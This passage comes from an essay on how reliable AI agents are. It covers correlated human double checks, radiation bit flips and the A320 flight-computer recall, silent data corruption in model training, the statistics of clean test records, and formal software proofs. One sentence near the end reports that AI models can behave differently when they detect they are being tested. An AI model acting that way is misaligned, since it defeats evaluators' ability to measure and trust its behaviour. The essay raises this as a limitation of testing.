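On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed further, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect, apart from weakening a safeguard. For example, one pilot has to call out "1,000 feet to go" before the plane reaches its assigned altitude. Crews missed this call about a third of the time, and the autopilot levelled the plane anyway. If someone had entered the wrong altitude, a controller might have noticed, and a collision warning system might have sounded if another plane was near. An accident usually requires several things to go wrong at once. Coincidences of this kind played a part in most of the major accidents that Dismukes and Berman had studied earlier.

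Crews can neglect one layer of protection for years without consequences because the other layers work so well. On eight of the 60 flights, the plane's speed, path or settings were still outside the limits at the point where the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but the crew continued. All eight crews got the plane within limits before landing. In Merritt and Klinect's much larger sample, crews abandoned only 5% of such approaches. A record of safe landings is therefore weak evidence that people are using their safeguards as intended.

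### Why human checks are not independent

In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual instead of automatic. The pilots could have noticed the setting during their preflight procedures, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after takeoff. They missed it each time. They later passed out from lack of oxygen, and the crash killed all 121 people on board. The same two people made all three checks, probably expecting the switch to be set correctly, so the checks were not independent. A switch that has been right on many earlier flights tends to look right, even to a pilot who turns to check it. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing".

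Copying data shows the same problem on a larger scale. With a single-entry error rate of 0.29%, two independent typists would both get a field wrong about 0.0008% of the time (0.0029²). The average error rate for double entry is 0.14%, roughly 170 times as high. Part of this gap may come from how errors were counted, because the two averages come from different studies with different rules. For example, an error already on the form may count against the typists in one study and not in another. The third person, who settles disagreements, can also choose wrongly. Independent typists would disagree on about 0.58% of fields, so a third person who chose wrongly in a quarter of these cases could produce the whole 0.14%. That seems a lot for someone who can look at the form, so shared causes, such as bad handwriting that misleads both typists, probably explain part of the gap.

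Hospitals have used double checks for decades, with disappointing results. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, so the second checker removed only 29% of the errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Often one nurse "primed" the other, for instance by saying what the answer should be. In this study, primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single check, although a double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

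Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning. These nurses may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, though an observational study can't establish that. The evidence on double checks is limited overall. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality.

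Rank also weakens checks. Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, but monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of those made by captains. Dismukes and Berman can't tell from this whether first officers notice fewer deviations or speak up about fewer of those they notice, but simulator studies suggest that they are less willing to challenge an error if the captain would lose face. Slips are also more common in crews that deliberately break rules. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an average of 3.9 unintentional errors on flights where the crew did so, and 2.1 on flights where they didn't. The crews that make the most errors may therefore also be the least likely to check each other well.

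### Putting a number on dependence

THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, has five formulas for the probability that someone gets a task wrong when the previous task has gone wrong. There is one for each level of dependence between the tasks, and an analyst chooses the level by judging, for example, how close together the tasks are in time and place. In the formulas, *P* is the probability of an error if nothing links the task to the one before.

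| Dependence | Probability of a second error | If *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that THERP's five dependence equations are all versions of one formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*P*. Here *P* is the chance of the second error on its own, and *a*, the degree of dependence, is the chance that the first error leads to the second. THERP sets *a* at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Even low dependence makes a double error much more likely. If two people each err once in 100 times, both will err once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, about once in 1,700 with low dependence, and about once in 200 with high dependence.

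The double-entry figures happen to fit high dependence. If both typists were wrong wherever an error survived, the second typist erred in 0.14/0.29 = 48% of the cases where the first did, close to the 50% given by the formula for high dependence. The match may be a coincidence, since some of the surviving errors probably came from the third person.

Engineers have used the formulas for more than 40 years, although Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values of *a* and recommended revising them. Yang and Park have started to test these values with data from students who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. For each pair of actions, they calculated *a* from how often students who got the first wrong also got the second wrong. This rate ranges from about 20% to 100% in their eight example pairs, always above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

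These results are preliminary and probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and the two estimates of 100% are based on only one and two students who got the first action wrong. Every example pair includes at least one double error, and a pair with none would give an estimate of zero. Most importantly, Yang and Park couldn't measure *P* without dependence, so they used a value of 0.1% from SPAR-H, but the first actions in their pairs went wrong 6% to 33% of the time. If the second action was hard in itself, with a *P* of 10%, the lowest estimate of *a* would fall from 20% to 11%.

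Yang and Park also found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, and about 40 points lower when they were different types of task. If larger studies confirm this, a second person will catch more errors by checking the work in a different way than by repeating what the first person did.

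## Hardware faults: cosmic rays and defective chips

Premise 2 is that no hardware or software is free of faults. Its defenders usually give the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit. This can happen, but cosmic rays are no longer the main cause of wrong results in large data centres, where defective chips are a much bigger problem.

### How a cosmic ray flips a bit

Most cosmic rays are protons from outside the solar system, probably thrown out by violent events such as exploding stars. When one hits the nucleus of an atom high in the atmosphere, the collision produces a shower of other particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they easily pass through air, the skin of an aircraft and the case of a computer.

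Most neutrons also pass through the chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and knocks out charged fragments, which leave a short trail of loose charge. A memory cell stores its bit as a small charge or voltage, so if enough of the loose charge reaches the cell, the bit flips. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip is undamaged and the cell works normally once a new value is written to it.

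In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) recalls that memory chips had trouble with bit flips around 1990, partly because of thorium, a radioactive impurity in the chips. Manufacturers removed the thorium, but chips still had many flips at altitude, including in experiments aboard Concorde, which cruised where the particle showers from cosmic rays are most intense.

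Ladkin doubts that anyone has properly shown neutrons to be the cause. He warns that he is writing from memory, but he recalls following the citations back to a single experiment, in which half of a memory chip sat in a neutron beam. That half had more flips, but mostly in one direction, and he would expect uncharged particles to cause equal numbers in each direction. This objection seems weak, because the charged fragments flip the bit, not the neutron itself. Many memory cells store one value as a charge and the other as its absence, so stray charge can easily affect one value more than the other.

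The rate of soft errors depends on altitude, space weather and the amount of memory. Radiation is significantly higher at normal flight altitudes of 8 to 14 km than on the ground, according to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*. During a solar storm in November 2025, radiation at high altitudes briefly rose to nearly ten times its normal level. Experts cited in *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, put the peak error rate in aircraft memory at around 60 per hour per gigabyte.

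If errors rise in proportion to radiation, a gigabyte of memory would have about six per hour on an ordinary flight. A small flight computer with one megabyte of memory would then have an error about once in 170 flight hours. These are estimates, and the true rate depends heavily on the type of memory. But they suggest that bit flips are routine in the air, even though computers very rarely endanger a flight.

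### Error-correcting memory and what it misses

One reason is error-correcting memory, which commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of 1s in a particular group of bits is odd or even, and the groups overlap. If one bit flips, the check fails for exactly the groups that contain it. This pattern of failures identifies the bit, and the memory flips it back.

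The usual version corrects one wrong bit in a group of 64 and detects two, though it can't repair them. Double errors are rare if flips are independent. A gigabyte holds about 125 million groups of 64 bits. Even at 60 flips an hour, two flips would land in the same group within the same hour only about once in 70,000 hours. (A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, which makes double errors more common than this.)

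*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists what these codes miss. Three or more flips in one group can go undetected, and so can errors on unprotected connections. The largest gap is errors in computation. If a processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores the 7 with matching check bits, and every later check passes because the code can only detect changes to a number after the computer stores it.

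*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a similar gap in aircraft. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but it doesn't protect the small stores inside the processor that hold the data it is working on. Chips hardened against radiation would help, but airliners don't use them because they are bigger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Aircraft designers rely mainly on several computers doing the same calculation, so that the others can outvote a faulty one.

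### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane, an Airbus A320, lost about 100 feet. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

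JetBlue traced the problem to one of the plane's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The drop probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA.

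Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that strong radiation from the Sun could corrupt data that the flight controls need in order to work. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), described a vulnerability in one type of ELAC when it ran a software version called L104. All earlier versions on the same hardware were safe. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevator (the control surface that raises or lowers the nose) far enough to overload the plane's structure. L104 was part of a safety programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

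Airlines had to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. On many planes, mechanics could upload it. ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* cites industry sources who expected a short grounding for about two-thirds of the affected jets, while hundreds might need new hardware. Under Airbus's first instructions, though, the replacement was an ELAC with the older software already installed, so both remedies reversed the same update.

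Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered may need the work, at three hours of labour each.

### How firmly the cause is established

Nobody has publicly shown that a particle hit the computer. SIDC reports that Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator built with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. That conclusion is reliable only if Airbus considered all the plausible causes.

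The Sun is an unlikely source. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) quotes researchers at the University of Surrey, who found that the plane was exposed to normal radiation for its altitude that day and called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling". SIDC also found no burst of solar particles at the time, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause. Airbus may still be right that a solar storm would make the same failure more likely.

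The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) runs the official investigation and released a preliminary report in January 2026. The text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool, doesn't mention radiation. It lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and describes the investigation as ongoing. When Daniels reviewed the case in May 2026, Airbus had released nothing further and he could "only guess at the cause".

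The evidence that an ELAC malfunctioned is fairly good, since JetBlue's engineers based that finding on flight recorder data. The evidence for the weakness in L104 is Airbus's analysis, which convinced regulators to act. The role of a cosmic ray is a plausible inference.

### The same particle, with different software

The space physicist Mathew Owens told Astronomy that a software update could hardly change how particles interact with a chip, so the older version presumably keeps the glitch caused by radiation from becoming serious.

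Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software didn't protect the function's data well enough. He helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the other two, and it logged each case. Ladkin suggests that L104 may instead have contained a new rule of the form "if the plane is in this state, move the elevator", and that a single wrong bit could make the plane appear to be in that state.

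Both explanations are guesses, but they would explain why the same hardware was safe with one software version and dangerous with the next. To Daniels, the timing also suggests that bit flips are fairly common and that most aircraft software copes with them. L104 had not been in service for long when the incident happened, and if flips were extremely rare, a new weakness would probably have gone unnoticed for years.

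An earlier accident supports the point about software, whether or not radiation played a part. In 2008 the nose of a Qantas A330 suddenly dropped over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of the plane's three sensor units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control software could handle most such spikes, but two of them about 1.2 seconds apart made it react as if the plane were about to stall. Airbus later redesigned the software that processes these readings. Astronomy writes that radiation may have caused the spikes by flipping a bit, but SIDC reports that the investigators considered this extremely unlikely.

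The A320 recall therefore gives little support to the argument that cosmic rays excuse a machine's mistakes. After an incident that caused 22 minor injuries, regulators banned the affected planes from carrying passengers until airlines had removed the weakness. Even if the particle was unavoidable, the failure apparently could have been avoided, because the older software prevented it.

### Defective chips

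Silent data corruption is a more common problem in data centres. Hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and other programs use the result as if it were right. Meta reported in July 2025 that this now affects about one device in a thousand. Soft errors had historically been reduced to about one fault per million devices.

Meta doesn't say what period either figure covers, so the thousandfold difference holds only if both cover the same length of time. Altenbernd and colleagues agree, however, that corruption from radiation is comparatively rare at ground level. If one device in a thousand is faulty, about one in 125 eight-chip servers would contain a faulty chip, and a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16.

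The usual cause is a defect in the silicon, from either manufacturing or wear. A modern processor has several cores that can each run their own calculations. A defective core may do nearly everything correctly but get one kind of calculation wrong for certain numbers. In one case at Meta, a single computation error caused rows to go missing from the output of a data-processing program.

Testing can't reliably find such defects, because there are too many cases to try. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different pairs. A tester who tried a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years to check one operation on one core. The result may also depend on voltage, clock speed and temperature, so a core that passes when cool may fail when hot. Some devices start to fail only after months of use.

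Meta therefore keeps testing chips after installing them. One tool tests each machine in the fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Another runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A third looks for cores on which programs crash in suspicious ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that this tool outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

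These faults can be hard to detect. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. In one experiment, three of the 15 made no errors. Another machine trained a model correctly for 450 steps before it started to go wrong. Some of the machines had passed the provider's checks when new and failed only after customers had used them for training.

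Measuring the errors changed how often they occurred. One machine produced almost no errors when Ma and colleagues compared its results after each part of the model, but it produced errors at every step when they compared results less often. They attribute the difference to the extra comparisons slowing the machine down and putting less strain on the chip.

### What a flipped bit does to a number in a model

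A language model consists of billions of numbers, and many developers store them in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits form the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and seven give its digits. The value is:

± 1.*digits* × 2^(*E* − 127)

*E* is the exponent bits read as a binary integer. Bit *j*, counting from 0, adds 2^*j* to *E* when it is 1. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For *j* = 4 the factor is 65,536, so a flip from 0 to 1 would turn 0.01 into about 655.

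Altenbernd and colleagues tested which bits matter by training a small language model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps. In one of every ten steps, they flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some of the multiplications. Flips in the sign and the digits had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted text. The effect of flips in the exponent depended on the bit:

| Exponent bit *j* | Factor if 0 becomes 1 | Effect on the trained model |
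|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 to 16 | None measurable |
| 3 | 256 | Worse predictions |
| 4 | 65,536 | Worse predictions |
| 5 to 7 | 4.3 billion to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Calculation breaks down |

"Breaks down" means that the computer produced a special value, NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it can spread through a whole model and stop the training, which at least makes the fault visible. Altenbernd and colleagues stress that they injected far more faults than occur in real clusters, so the results show which faults are dangerous but not how often they cause damage.

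### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied real faults by pairing each faulty machine with a healthy one, giving both the same training task and comparing the results. The results from healthy machines always matched bit for bit, so any difference had to come from a fault.

Some of the machines got individual numbers wrong by huge factors, but the effect on each training step was small. A training step calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter of the model to improve its predictions. On the worst machine, the error was never more than 5.1% of the size of the gradient. Models trained from scratch on the faulty machines had practically the same prediction error as those trained on healthy ones, but their parameters slowly drifted apart, so the faults led to a different model that was about equally good.

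Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's by no more than shuffling the training questions would cause. The exception was one machine on a test of everyday reasoning. After a fault near the end of training, its model got 0% of the questions right, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model. The same machine produced normal results on other tests.

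These experiments used one machine at a time and fairly short training runs. Large runs use thousands of chips for months, and a wrong gradient from one chip can enter the update for all of them. Google estimated that such errors would affect Gemini training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on about 16,000 chips to silent data corruption.

Meta's figure equals one interruption per 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly 400 years of continuous work for a single chip. It counts only the cases Meta noticed and traced, so the true rate of corruption is higher, perhaps much higher. Even a fault that is rare over a single chip's lifetime happens regularly in a large cluster.

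### Catching the errors during training

Developers could run every calculation twice, but that would roughly double the cost. In *TrainSDC* (August 2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues looked for cheaper protection by first finding out which faults do lasting harm. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers, and they repeated this for different parts of two small models.

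Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers a model compares to determine which earlier words are relevant, did the most lasting damage but caused only a small jump in the model's prediction error. Faults in most other parts caused a large jump, which faded as training continued. An alarm based on prediction error would probably miss the more damaging faults.

TrainSDC therefore has three parts:

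- It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It checks whether numbers elsewhere in the model suddenly grow or shrink on one chip but not on the others.
- It multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the calculation and divides them by the same factor afterwards.

If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the system discards the step and repeats it. The multiplication instead makes bit flips less harmful. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has an *E* of 107, in which bit 4 is 0, so flipping that bit would make the gradient 65,536 times too large. Multiplying by 2¹⁵ raises *E* to 122, in which bit 4 is 1. The same flip would then make the gradient 65,536 times too small, which is safer because one gradient near zero does little harm, while a huge one can spoil the whole update.

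Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on two models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and injected faults in practically every step. When they corrupted ten numbers each time, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 4.0 and 5.4 in the unprotected models. An alarm based on jumps in prediction error added almost no overhead but hardly reduced this rise. With TrainSDC, perplexity was practically the same as without faults. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training collapsed, but with TrainSDC perplexity rose by less than 0.2. TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on the larger model and 6.76% on the smaller one.

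The main weakness of the test is that every injected fault was temporary. When TrainSDC repeated a step, Xia and colleagues switched the faults off, so the repeat was always correct. A defective core might make the same mistake both times, and then the two fingerprints would match. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating some of the work on a different machine, which would catch this. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and the overhead of protecting a much larger one might be different.

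### Faults while a model is in use

An AI agent depends on hardware mostly during inference, when a finished model produces answers. A temporary fault during this stage usually affects only one answer, because the model's parameters stay the same. A defective chip is worse because it can affect many users until someone removes it. Meta warns that a single persistent fault can give thousands of people wrong results, and that the errors can bypass rules on privacy or data integrity. Finding the source can take hundreds of engineers.

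Altenbernd and colleagues summarise several studies in which researchers injected faults during inference. The damage depends on the model's design, the number format and which bit is affected. One group found that random bit flips degrade the output of language models more than people had assumed, and that larger models are no more resistant. These experiments measure what a flip can do to an answer, but establishing how often hardware spoils an agent's work would require counting errors on the machines that run it. The available error rates come mostly from training, and they are far too low to explain the failures that users of agents complain about.

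## Why software cannot be shown to be free of faults

Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start and cause a failure only when some input triggers them. Software does not wear out as a chip does, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs turn up in use.

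People who rely on premise 2 often run together three claims about these faults:

- All software has faults.
- No general method can find every fault in every program.
- Testing cannot show that a program has no faults.

The claim about general methods is a theorem. The claim about testing is true unless a program has so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. But "all software has faults" is only a generalisation from experience, and false if taken literally, because people have proved some programs correct. None of the three claims implies anything about how often a program fails.

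### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an airline tests its refund agent on *n* refunds and finds no mistakes. If the agent gets each refund wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make such a record very unlikely, so the airline can rule it out. By convention, it rules out any *p* that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* that remains possible satisfies:

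(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if the agent handles 300 refunds without a mistake, the airline can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. To claim less than one failure in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 refunds without a mistake. At 100 refunds a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a mistake every ten days on average.

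*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

A test needs more trials if the system fails during it. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 538 with twenty. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance or use a method that allows for stopping early, because adding trials until the record looks good enough lets too many bad systems pass.

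Developers often run far fewer trials per task. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for building company agents, requires three to five runs of each test case, and all must succeed. Five clean runs of one case show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on that case less than 45% of the time. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too crude for so few trials.) Testing many different cases provides more evidence about the agent's overall failure rate, but not much more about any single case.

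### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Such tests cannot practically show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this argument about software on which lives depend. They considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years.

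They also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

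Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that tests tend to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is one in 11.

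These limits matter much less for ordinary office agents, because running 3,000 test refunds is practical. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) considers it feasible to measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject any fixed limit, since how much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget.

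Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful output, and one well-known test set has 520 prompts, which is enough. For rare, catastrophic harms, existing test sets are too small by several orders of magnitude. An agent that may get one task in 100 wrong should therefore still be measured, even though no test can prove it perfect.

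### What the rule assumes about the test tasks

The rule of three applies only if the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work. If the airline tests only refunds for single passengers, it learns nothing about group bookings, even from 3,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

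The tasks also have to be independent. If the airline produces 3,000 tests by rewording 30 bookings 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would support a limit of only about 10%. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. Successive decisions in such software can affect one another, so Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best". They also found that even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims from records that note each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger.

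Testers must also recognise failures when they occur. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which left more doubt about whether the simulation was accurate and the answers were marked correctly. If an automatic marker uses the same outdated refund policy as the agent, it will mark the agent's incorrect refunds as correct, however many it checks.

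AI models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as Kaur notes, so a model with a clean test record may behave worse at work. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical limits for agents with dangerous capabilities, warns against treating such limits as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

### Evidence from how people built the software

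Engineers can also judge a program by its design. Aviation standards, for example, require developers to meet more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Rushby describes a standard with 57 objectives for one level of criticality and 65 for the next. He asks why eight more objectives should reduce the expected failure rate from about one in 100,000 hours to one in 10 million.

His answer, which builds on an idea of Littlewood's, is that such work is evidence of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability. Since a perfect program never fails:

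probability of failure ≤ probability that the program is imperfect

If an assessor is 99.99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it will ever fail is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds for the program's whole life, so it can support claims that would take thousands of years to test.

A developer's record is not enough to justify the 99.99%. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in all of *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is only 92%. Reaching 99.99% this way would take almost 10,000 successful projects.

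Proof can provide stronger evidence, even if it covers only part of a program. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a billion runs takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If developers can prove that the program is correct on inputs that account for 99.9% of runs, they need only about 3 million such runs on the remaining inputs. This assumes that they know exactly how often each input occurs in use.

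The argument that a program has no faults works best for very simple programs. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same is true of an agent built on a language model, so its developers can't use this argument, though it may work for software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency.

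### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Defenders of agents can also appeal to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting every list correctly. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose somebody had a perfect checker for sorting programs. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, sorts a list correctly. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

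The theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can give correct answers for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest, and people can still prove that a particular program is correct. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so someone could check them all in principle, though usually not in practice.

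### Two programs with proofs

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a mathematical specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. It revealed well over 100 faults in the code, after earlier testing and use had revealed 16.

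The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some low-level code and the hardware all worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof still depends on the hardware, so a defective chip can make a proved program fail. The seL4 proofs also did not cover timing, and in 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from processors by measuring how long operations take.

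CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues reported on three years of testing CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 faults across these compilers.

The faults in CompCert were outside the proved part. Some were in the code that reads the source program, which the proof did not yet cover. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Testing found no faults in the proved middle stages, where the other compilers had many. A newer version then produced no wrong code in about six years of processor time.

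In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 faults in three other proved systems, each of which runs across several computers. They traced the faults to mistaken assumptions about the unproved parts.

Rushby considers a mistake in the formal description the greatest danger in a proof, followed by gaps in what the proof covers. He worries least about faults in the proof-checking software, and in 2009 he knew of no case in which such a fault had let a false claim into wider use. He leaves wrong requirements out of this ranking because they can make any method fail, but they seem to be the main source of failures in safety-critical systems.

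So people can remove practically all the faults from an important piece of software, but this is expensive, and a complete system still includes parts that have not been proved correct.

### Tasks without a full specification

A proof that software is correct needs a precise definition of "correct". The CompCert compiler has one, because the C language has rules for what each program should do. A refund agent has only a policy document, which may contradict itself and will not cover every case. If a customer asks for an exception after a death in the family, two experienced clerks could reasonably decide differently. Nobody can prove that the agent always gives the right result unless that result can be defined for every request.

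*Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore defines success more loosely. A test checks whether the agent gathered the required evidence, stayed within its limits and reached an acceptable outcome. It usually does not require a fixed order of steps, because several orders may be valid. This is sensible for testing, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

Parts of the task can have exact rules. The airline could specify that no refund may exceed the price of the ticket, and enforce this with a few lines of ordinary software that developers could prove correct. The proof would leave open whether the customer was entitled to the refund. (Formal mathematics is an exception among the tasks people give to AI, because a computer can check every step of a proof.)

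### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argues that errors are a predictable result of how developers train and test language models. The paper proves that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, leads to errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. If the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues then imagine testing the classifier on a set of statements, half of them valid and half random but plausible errors. They show that:

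model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of possible valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration that is expected to be small after pretraining. *V*/*E* is also small for birthdays, since each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. A model that can't distinguish correct birthdays from wrong ones will therefore often produce wrong ones.

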